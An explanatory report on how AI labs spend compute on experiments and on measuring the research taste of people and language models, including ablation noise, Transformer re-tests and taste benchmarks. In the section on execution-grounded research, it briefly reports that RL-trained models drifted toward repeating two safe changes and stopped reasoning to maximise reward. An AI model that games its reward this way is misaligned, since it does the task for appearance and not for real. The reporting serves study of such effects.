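Using judgment to choose which ideas to test reduces the number of runs and raises the share of apparent gains that are real. If the earlier team, with 30 good ideas among 1,000, gives every idea nine runs, it accepts about 25 real gains and 22 useless changes. If it tests only the 100 ideas it judges best, which include 15 of the good ones, it accepts about 13 real gains and 2 useless changes, with a tenth of the runs.

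Some agent systems include a simple version of sequential testing. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that search for better training code. If a gain is within the noise that the system has measured, the agents must confirm it with a second seed before building on the new code.

For the largest models, even two runs of the same recipe may be impractical. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes no extra training, but the checkpoints share the same starting weights and data order, so the estimate can miss some of the variation between separate runs.

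### When the larger model disagrees

Repeating a trial on a small model gives a more precise result for that model, but the result may not hold for a large one, for several reasons. Short trials favour changes that help early, such as the GELU layer that led in Shazeer's short runs but tied in the long one. Deeper networks can become unstable where shallower ones were fine. A trial on a small model might also lead researchers to reject text that a larger one could use. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which seem like excellent training text but are so specialised that they can make small models worse.

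A made-up example shows how a ranking can reverse. Researchers often find that loss falls with training compute *C* along a smooth curve, and fit a formula such as

loss = *L* + *b* × *C*^(−0.3)

where *L* is the level the loss approaches with unlimited compute and *b* is how far above that level it starts. Suppose recipe A has *L* = 1.80 and *b* = 1.20, and recipe B has *L* = 1.70 and *b* = 1.35.

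| Compute, as a multiple of the smallest trial | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.050 | A, by 0.050 |
| 2 | 2.775 | 2.797 | A, by 0.022 |
| 4 | 2.592 | 2.591 | B, by 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.951 | 1.870 | B, by 0.081 |

A team that ran only the smallest trial would choose A and end up with the worse large model. A team that ran all three small sizes would see A's lead disappearing, and a fitted curve would predict that B wins. For this reason, teams test promising changes at increasing sizes and track how the gap changes. Chen and colleagues used this method to filter candidates in their search for the Lion optimizer.

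Fitted curves magnify noise, however. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.008, as they did for the 300-million-parameter model, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.011. Predicting the gap at 1,000 times the compute from runs at sizes 1 and 4 roughly triples that to 0.034, even if the team already knows the exponent. The predicted gap of 0.08 in this example is still more than twice the error, but many real gains are smaller. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), which fits curves of this kind, trains a 50-million-parameter model five times, works out how much of the variation comes from the limited validation text, and attributes the rest to the seed.

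### Two large re-tests

By 2020 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 of these changes with the same training recipe, on a model with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped were mostly small, like Shazeer's gated layers, or added parameters or slowed the model, or had originally been developed in the codebase used for the re-test. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had produced from the original architecture, did worse than the ordinary Transformer on a summarisation task, scoring 10.76 against 17.78.

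To check whether the fault was their own, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 changes to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried to improve the results of one change, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that improvements to the Transformer often depend on details of the code and the task where they were first found.

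Narang and colleagues tested every change with settings that already suited the ordinary Transformer, but a change might need its own learning rate to show its value. They argued that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. This is reasonable for someone who wants an easy improvement to an existing recipe, but less convincing as a judgment on the ideas themselves, because other people had spent years tuning the baseline.

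Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change on about 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. To measure noise, they trained the baseline with three seeds, which scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Using a threshold of two standard deviations, they found that six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference. With 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false result is about 62%, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which left only two improvements.

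One change was Softpick. The attention layer ordinarily gives every word in view some weight, but Softpick gives zero weight to words that get less than an average share. It gained 0.9 points. The other change was HybridNorm, which moves one of the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

These verdicts depend on a noise estimate from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The evidence for Softpick is better than this suggests, because Zhao and colleagues trained it twice more with new seeds and got 49.05 and 49.31, both above the best baseline run. The gain hardly shrank, so the winner's curse does not seem to explain it.

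They then tested 12 of the changes on a 3-billion-parameter model. All three HybridNorm runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. This happened because moving the normalization step lets numbers inside the network grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Researchers had described this instability in 2020, so someone who knew that literature might have predicted the failure. Two other changes also broke down, one only at step 18,300, so a short check on the large model would have missed it.

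Seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful on the small model all helped on the larger one, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and two bad changes were still bad. But the ranking changed. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while a combination of two established components, whose effect at 1.2 billion parameters was too small to distinguish from noise, came first. The seven gains share a single baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all of them are too high. With only seven changes and one run each, the change in ranking could also be chance. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a 1.2-billion-parameter trial can show whether a change helps, but not which of several helpful changes will help most.

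Choosing the wrong measure caused a much larger error than noise did. One change, Sigmoid Attention, gave a validation loss only 2.4% worse than the baseline but a benchmark average 16 points lower. Validation loss, the steadiest score, was therefore a poor guide to what the model could do. Narang and colleagues had found a closer relationship between loss and performance on later tasks, with rank correlations of 0.87, 0.80 and 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A team needs both measures, because loss separates small differences well and benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model.

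Testing changes on small models first and then on larger ones also eliminates those that help only large models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that some of the changes they rejected might be useful in models larger than any they tried. They also implemented HyperConnections without part of its original design because their shared code didn't support that part, so its poor result is weak evidence about the full version.

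### How one team chose its tests

Hugging Face's account of building SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, describes one way to deal with these limits. The team started from an existing architecture that already worked and added each successful change to the baseline for the next test. Its advice is to "identify what's worth testing, not just how to run tests". The team skipped any change that would not clearly help either the intended use or the training itself, and it avoided exhaustive grid searches.

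Hugging Face ran most of its architecture trials on a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors. For others it used the full 3-billion-parameter model but only 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final run's. Developers of much larger models have to shrink their trials further. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, but its developers ran some ablations on a model that used only half a billion per token. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that does harm at small scale will also do harm at large scale, but one that helps needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it.

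In a typical trial, the team tested a way to save memory. The heads in an attention layer search the text in parallel, and each stores information about every earlier word, which takes a lot of memory once people start using the model. Heads can share this information, so the team trained versions with different amounts of sharing, adjusting the number of layers to keep the models about the same size. Sharing among two, four or eight heads made little difference to quality, while sharing among 16 or all 32 clearly hurt it. The team chose groups of four. Finding little difference was useful here because it meant the team could save memory with little effect on quality.

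It also dropped one benchmark, SIQA, because the scores were too noisy, and did not test a newer way of compressing the same memory because its training code did not support that method.

Developing SmolLM3 took more than 100 ablations. The trials for the main training phase used 69,120 GPU-hours, those for a later phase 46,080, and the main run itself 276,480. Despite these trials, an unexpected scaling problem forced a restart, which together with debugging used another 46,080 GPU-hours. In total, the trials, restart and debugging used 58% as many GPU-hours as the main run.

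### What laboratories spend on experiments

The big AI companies devote a much larger share of their compute to experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies. For each, they divided the estimated cost of training its released models by its total spending on compute for research and development.

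| Company | Period | Compute spending on R&D | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Besides ablations, the remaining share includes generating artificial training data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. The figures also measure money rather than calculations, and experiments use processors less efficiently than a long final run. For OpenAI, Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. It also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The share of about 10% is therefore a rough estimate.

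Denain and Wu also tested whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are left out. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that went to experiments.

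### Fewer tests for larger models

If a company spends nine times as much on other research compute as on its final run, and puts all of it into trials, it can afford nine full-size trials. It could instead run 90 trials at a tenth of the cost or 900 at a hundredth. These numbers stay the same as models grow only if the research budget grows as fast as the cost of the final run. On fixed hardware, a final run ten times larger leaves room for a tenth as many trials of the same relative size. A team can keep running as many trials by not scaling them up, but this widens the gap between the trial and final models and raises the risk that the ranking of changes reverses at full scale.

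Hugging Face's 69,120 GPU-hours for ablations would cover about 240 trials of the 1-billion-parameter model but, judging by the compute used in the main run, only about 27 trials of the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They would cover only a quarter of the main run itself. If 3% of candidate changes were good, choosing blindly would include about seven good changes in the 240 small trials but, on average, fewer than one in the 27 larger ones, even with no repeat runs. If judgment raised the share of good changes to 15%, the 27 larger trials would include about four.

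## How well people and models pick the better idea before testing it

In the earlier examples, we assumed that a researcher could raise the hit rate from 3% to 15% by choosing which ideas to test. Researchers have only recently started to measure how well people and language models make such choices.

### What an imperfect judge is worth

Suppose 30 of a team's 1,000 ideas would work, and a judge passes 70% of the good ideas and rejects 70% of the bad ones. The team then tests 21 good ideas and 291 bad ones, so about 6.7% of the ideas it tests work, and nine good ideas go untested. If the judge is right about 90% of each kind, the team tests 27 good ideas and 97 bad ones, and about 22% of them work.

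The calculation is simplest with odds, here 30 good ideas to 970 bad ones:

odds after judging = odds before × (share of good ideas passed ÷ share of bad ideas passed)

A judge who is right 70% of the time about both good and bad ideas multiplies the odds that a chosen idea is good by 70/30, or 2.3. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by nine. When bad ideas are this common, rejecting more of them raises the hit rate more than passing more of the good ones. A judge who passes half of the good ideas and rejects 95% of the bad ones raises the hit rate to 24%, while one who passes 95% of the good ideas and rejects half of the bad ones raises it to less than 6%.

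Losing good ideas matters more when a team is short of ideas than when it is short of compute. With enough compute for 100 tests, the team finds three improvements on average without a judge, about seven with the 70% judge and 22 with the 90% judge. With enough compute to test every idea, it finds 30 without a judge and only 21 with the 70% judge. Most teams are probably shorter of compute, because language models can write thousands of ideas.

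Most tests of judgment use another measure, how often a judge shown two ideas picks the better one, so guessing gets 50%. To convert between the two measures, suppose the judge scores every idea, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of the same width, with good ideas scoring higher on average.

| Picks the good idea from a mixed pair | Passes good ideas and rejects bad ones | Hit rate among the ideas passed | Good ideas among the judge's top 100 |
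|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 3% | 3 |
| 60% | 57% | 4% | 5 |
| 77% | 70% | 6.7% | 12 |
| 96.5% | 90% | 22% | 26 |

Being slightly better than guessing therefore helps little. To put 15 of the 30 good ideas in the top 100, the judge in the earlier example would have to pick the better idea about 83% of the time.

### Predicting measured results

The obvious way to check a judge's picks among recipe changes is to run the experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test based on conference papers, in which a model reads a research goal and two competing ideas, then predicts which one scored higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that looked up related papers. Those models are now old, and *Teaching Language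 Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports better results from small models fine-tuned on past outcomes. Pairs from published papers also leave out most of the ideas that researchers tried and dropped, which are the ones a judge needs to screen out.

According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), most research agents still run every candidate. Some let a model choose which ideas to run in full, while others avoid this because models often judge their own work unreliably.

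Few research questions have recorded results for both ideas, so other tests score answers by expert preference, citation counts, or what a field went on to publish, none of which shows that an idea works.

### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Safety research is a hard case because many of its questions concern future systems that nobody can test yet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

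Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, only strong-confidence preferences matched clearly more often than chance, at 68%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs of proposals, covering 50 proposals in total.

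Their estimate of 77% for human accuracy applies only to these clear cases. For each proposal in a pair, they drew a score from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set its label, then checked whether the two scores ranked the pair the same way as the labels. Counting only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 of the 92. Leaving out four proposals that appear ten times each gives about 70%. One researcher set about 40% of the labels, so a model's score depends a good deal on how well it predicts that person's judgments.

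The 19 models' scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the strongest models on other tests did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at roughly plus or minus ten points. The top score is also subject to the winner's curse, since the best of 19 judges flipping coins independently on 92 pairs would reach 60% about half the time. A better sign for Fable 5 is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

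If these preferences predicted which ideas work, a 60% judge who passed about half of all ideas would cut the average number of tests per improvement from 33 to about 25, and a 77% judge would cut it to 15. Nobody has run the proposals to check whether the preferences do predict this.

The researchers also had an advantage, as one reader pointed out when the benchmark came out, because they could talk and revise their answers while each model answered alone. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. He thought a discussion between models was less necessary, since a good reasoning model should gain at least as much from extra thinking time.

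The models made some systematic mistakes. They dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, even though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

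Five models also rated which proposal in each pair was newer, more important or easier to carry out. Their novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but barely with the models' own choices. The models' choices followed their importance ratings, which predicted the researchers' preferences poorly. So the models could often tell which idea was newer, but gave novelty less weight than the researchers did.

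### Why the experts disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
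| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

An experiment could settle disagreements about expected results, and a second reading would clear up misreadings, but no experiment can show how much novelty should count against practicality. A model that always agreed with the experts would have copied their priorities as well as their predictions, and only the predictions bear on whether an idea works. This is less of a problem for recipe changes, because people largely agree on the goal.

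In a small trial from December 2025, one group's judgment of research proposals predicted another's poorly. A team generated 40 proposals with a language model and entered its two favorites anonymously in the selection for an Anthropic research fellowship, against proposals by professional researchers. One came last and the other 37th of 74. The selectors did not notice that a model had written either proposal.

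### Whether such a test trains the skill it measures

AI companies can also use a benchmark for taste to train their models. One reader objected that TASTE looked much like a test of general research taste, and that Anthropic could now use it to improve its models. That would speed up AI development in general, not only safety research.

One TASTE author replied that companies will build taste benchmarks anyway in areas with a clear score, since those are easier to build and expand. TASTE covers safety questions that have no such score. He also doubted that training for one hard-to-check kind of research carries over to others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did. He granted that it may carry over better in future, and that many such benchmarks would help developers find training methods that carry over. He expected the method of collecting reliable preferences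 to matter more than the 92 pairs.

The reply is convincing about TASTE itself, because a test with a ten-point margin of error can hardly guide training, and a company that wants better recipes can run ablations and train on the results. It is less convincing about the method, because any lab can pair up its own researchers, record their confidence and train a model on what they agree about. The author expected safety researchers to use the method far more than others, and thought others would probably have worked it out anyway.

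### What the field did next

TastyBench, an early-stage test from 2025, uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations as a sign of how much it helped other researchers, which avoids the need for a panel of experts. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models, each with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over their first 15 months.

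A model then read short descriptions of the ideas, two at a time, and picked the one it expected to gather citations faster. The developers used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn its choices into a ranking, which they compared with the real citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, the correlation reached 0.525. The developers treated this as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, but acknowledged that without human scores they couldn't say whether the models were worse than people.

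All 38 papers already had at least 20 citations, so the models had to tell successful papers from very successful ones, which is much harder than telling good ideas from useless ones. Citations also depend on how fashionable the topic is and who wrote the paper.

The largest of these tests, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

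One score measures how much a proposal's citations overlap with those of the most similar 2026 paper, and how much a paper's citations overlap with those of the most similar proposal. For the other, a language model judges whether a proposal and a paper agree on the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with rarer agreements counting for more. Human papers don't resemble each other much on either score. In machine learning systems, for example, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another and found scores of 21% for citations and 14% for ideas. They call the score between human papers the human level, and the models' proposals reached on average 26% of it for citations and 18% for ideas.

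Part of that gap arises because a few hundred proposals have fewer chances of a match than thousands of papers. When Zhong and colleagues raised the number of proposals to the number of human papers, the scores rose a little and levelled off far below the human level. The models proposed the same problems as researchers much more often than the same solutions. With an assigned topic, proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout shared the problem of 10% of the human papers in machine learning systems and the approach of fewer than 1%. When the human papers were compared with each other, the figures were 28% and 4%.

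However, a model that matches the field's ideas does not necessarily have good ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers who did not know where the documents came from rated its proposals lowest. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found a similar pattern across 624 forecasting rounds. Qwen2.5, an older open model, beat GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 did worse than GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5 also made broader forecasts, which come true more easily than precise ones, but the researchers could not tell how much of its lead came from that.

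Zhong and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with what researchers chose to do, not merit, and that a weak paper counts as much as a strong one. Publication is an especially poor guide to recipe changes, because a proposal counts as a miss both when a laboratory has tried the idea, found it useless and never written it up, and when the idea is good but nobody has tried it.

To check whether unmatched proposals might be overlooked opportunities, 11 reviewers rated 192 documents, half human papers and half AI proposals. They gave proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and papers 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 for those that didn't, which suggests that most unmatched ideas were worse. But expected success is a guess, and prejudice against machine writing may have lowered the scores, since the reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals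 as AI-written, though they also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work.

### The next step in a real project

Much of research consists of smaller decisions about what to do next, and these don't always have a right answer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has a model choose between two plausible directions for the same project, and uses the choices to describe the model's taste without scoring them as right or wrong.

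Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that scores models' proposed next steps against researchers' own. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

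Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic calls the result an early signal of better judgment, but warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with people because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

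The marking is closer to real outcomes than citations or expert preferences are, because the judge has access to what eventually solved the problem. But nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to estimate where it would have led. A Claude judge might also favour Claude's suggestions. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore didn't always favour Claude's suggestions, though it could still have had a smaller bias towards them.

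Together, the two results give a rough idea of what would happen across a whole project. If *d* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, the model wins

0.64 *d* + 0.20 (1 − *d*)

of all comparisons, which reaches one half only when *d* is about 68%. A researcher who went wrong less often than that would lose by always taking the model's advice. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but mainly to someone who already suspects that the work has gone off course.

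## How research taste is learned, by people and by models

Researchers learn which experiments are worth running mainly by seeing how earlier ones turned out, both their own and those they learn about from papers, textbooks and colleagues. We can therefore think of taste as a stock of knowledge that grows with new experience and decays over time.

### A stock that grows and goes stale

Research taste declines because people forget and fields change. Someone who spent years tuning image classifiers has a good sense of what improves a classifier. That sense is less reliable for language models, and it may mislead them about a model a hundred times larger than any they have trained.

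Suppose a researcher learns from 100 experiments a year, and a quarter of what they know becomes useless each year. Their knowledge levels off at 400 experiments' worth, where they lose 100 a year and gain 100. If they learned twice as much from each experiment, it would level off at 800. If they learned at the original rate but half their knowledge became useless each year, it would level off at 200. In the original case, a textbook worth 400 experiments would at first double what a researcher at the 400 level knows, but less than a third of that gain would remain after four years.

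These numbers are invented, but some consequences of the model don't depend on them. Experiment compute lets a team test changes and also learn something about which changes to try next. A team that already has very good taste can't improve it much by hiring more people to watch the same experiments. It has to run more experiments or learn more from each one. A language model starts out having read roughly everything ever written, but that advantage fades unless new results keep coming in.

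Research taste is hard to practice because feedback is slow. A researcher who picks between two layer designs may find out within a day whether the choice was right, but one who picks a three-month project waits three months. Advice to students therefore tends to focus on getting feedback sooner. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests listing research ideas and asking an experienced researcher to rate them. Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks at Google DeepMind, suggests guessing what a mentor will say before asking. Both exercises replace experimental results with the judgment of someone who has seen many experiments, so the student also learns the mentor's mistakes.

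Developers can train a language model on either kind of verdict.

### Learning from published results

The largest early attempt used measured results. Untrained models did no better than guessing in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, but its main subject was whether training could change that. The method had four steps:

1. A language model read papers from AI conferences and described each idea without mentioning its results.
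2. The researchers paired ideas that appeared in the same paper, so that both had gone through similar tests.
3. They labelled as the winner whichever idea did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
4. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs to name the winner, and added a program that searched for related older papers and summarised them.

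The test used 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 51% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so it apparently helped most when the model already knew a lot about recent AI research.

The researchers also tried to teach GPT-4.1 to reason its way to an answer. They had it write out its reasoning, kept the cases where it reached the right answer, and trained it on those. Accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than with no training. They suspected that the model was mostly guessing and had often reached the right answer through bad reasoning, so training on those cases taught it nothing.

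The comparison with people used 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each of 45 pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Taking the best person on each topic gives 27 (60.0%), but that figure is biased upward because the same pairs were used to choose the best people and to score them. With only 45 pairs, the system's lead over the majority vote is suggestive, and its lead over the best individuals is only two pairs.

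The last test used unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for an earlier study, at an average of 103 hours per idea. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so a judge who expected most new ideas to fail might have done well.

A trained judge might also have learned shortcuts, such as preferring whichever idea has more mathematics in it. A language model proposed hundreds of possible shortcuts, and the researchers checked the 289 that were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong. The system averaged 81% accuracy when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one, so shortcuts may explain part of its success but probably not most of it. If its overall 77% accuracy held for recipe changes, it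 would raise a 3% hit rate to about 6.7% by the earlier conversion.

Models not trained specifically to predict experiment results have improved since. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether an idea would raise or lower the score 82% of the time on a set of data-science contests. Half of those ideas were attempts to lower the score, which probably made the direction easier to guess.

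### A smaller model and a different test

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* repeated the exercise in 2026 with models of about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results into public leaderboards. The team built 11,488 pairs of ideas, kept 869 for testing, and labelled each pair with the idea that scored higher on a particular benchmark. After fine-tuning on these labels, Qwen3-8B reached 77.1% accuracy, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

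Both studies showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted the pair as right only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, which is about what Qwen3-8B scored before training. A model that guessed at random but picked the same idea in both orders would score 50%.

The 77.1% is less impressive than it looks because the test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so a model could do well by learning which families of methods usually rank near the top. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 46%, no better than GPT-5. On the test pairs from the 2025 study, it scored 63%, and a version trained to reason scored 67%.

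Training a model on examples of reasoning gave 37.5% accuracy, and further reinforcement learning with a reward for each right answer raised this to 71.35%. When the team skipped the examples and used only the reward, the model gradually stopped reasoning. After they penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before naming a winner, yet its accuracy was still 72.7%. Like Shazeer with his gated layers, the model could often pick something that worked without usefully explaining why.

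### Citations as a label

Experimental results are scarce, but nearly every paper has a citation count. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and labelled the paper with far more citations in each pair as the better one. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and got a reward of one if it picked the more cited paper and zero otherwise.

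Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, a practically equal result on 1,000 test pairs. The skill carried over to papers from 2025, published after the training period (83.1%), and to pairs that differed in their peer-review scores (88.5%). It carried over less well between fields: training on computer science papers alone raised the physics score by 6.5 points, compared with 17 points from training on papers from every field.

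Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The second model read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73% when an untrained judge assigned the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't come from what the judge had learned about citations.

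Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ran any of the ideas. Citations are as flawed a label here as in the tests of untrained models. Abstracts also usually include results, so the judge was often rating finished work, which is easier than rating a proposal.

### Letting experiments mark the ideas

The most direct way to learn research taste is to run experiments and see the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea in plain language, has a model write the code, runs it on a cluster and returns the score. They used it on two problems. The first was to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics through post-training, the further training that follows the initial run. The second came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss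 in the least time.

In one approach, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, saw the scores, and used them to propose another batch. Some of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had scored well, and the rest had to be different from anything tried before.

| | Post-training, accuracy | NanoGPT, minutes to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 48.0% | 35.9 |
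| Best recipe from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 |

The human entry for post-training was the best solution on the leaderboard of a Stanford course. Sonnet's 0.6-point lead over it could easily be luck, because its 69.4% is the highest of many scores on the same validation questions. Sonnet found that recipe in an early round by simplifying the standard reward method and then tuning the settings, and made no progress after that. On NanoGPT, the search nearly halved the training time, but contestants building on one another's records had already cut it to about a ninth of that.

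In the other approach, Si and colleagues used the scores to train the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that proposed the ideas, through reinforcement learning. They rewarded each idea with its score, or with zero if the code failed to run. The average accuracy of the model's post-training ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, which was still below the starting recipe's accuracy. The best idea in each round did not improve.

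Reinforcement learning taught the model to favor safe ideas. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, so the model reasoned less. On NanoGPT, 51 of its first 128 ideas were one of two simple changes (swapping the normalization layer, or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints), and by the end 119 of 128 were. Repeating two reliable changes can give a good average but finds nothing new, so reinforcement learning didn't improve the best results. The comparison with the search isn't quite fair, though, because the search used stronger models.

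Training a model on the NanoGPT problem alone also took up to 29,000 GPU-hours. Each of the 68 rounds tested 128 ideas, and each idea could use eight GPUs for 25 minutes. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Published papers leave out most failed ideas, so a model trained on pairs drawn from them learns to tell good ideas from slightly better ones but gets little practice at rejecting useless ones.

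Some of the labels are probably also wrong, because researchers have a strong incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. Most of the published Transformer changes that Narang and colleagues re-tested gave no meaningful improvement, but a model trained on the original papers would have learned that many of them help.

Companies could get better labels by running the experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated what this would cost when training a model to propose recipe changes. Reinforcement learning at an ordinary scale requires scoring 25,600 proposals. If each score takes 45 GPU-hours, enough to train a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens, the total is about 1.15 million GPU-hours, or more than $16 million.

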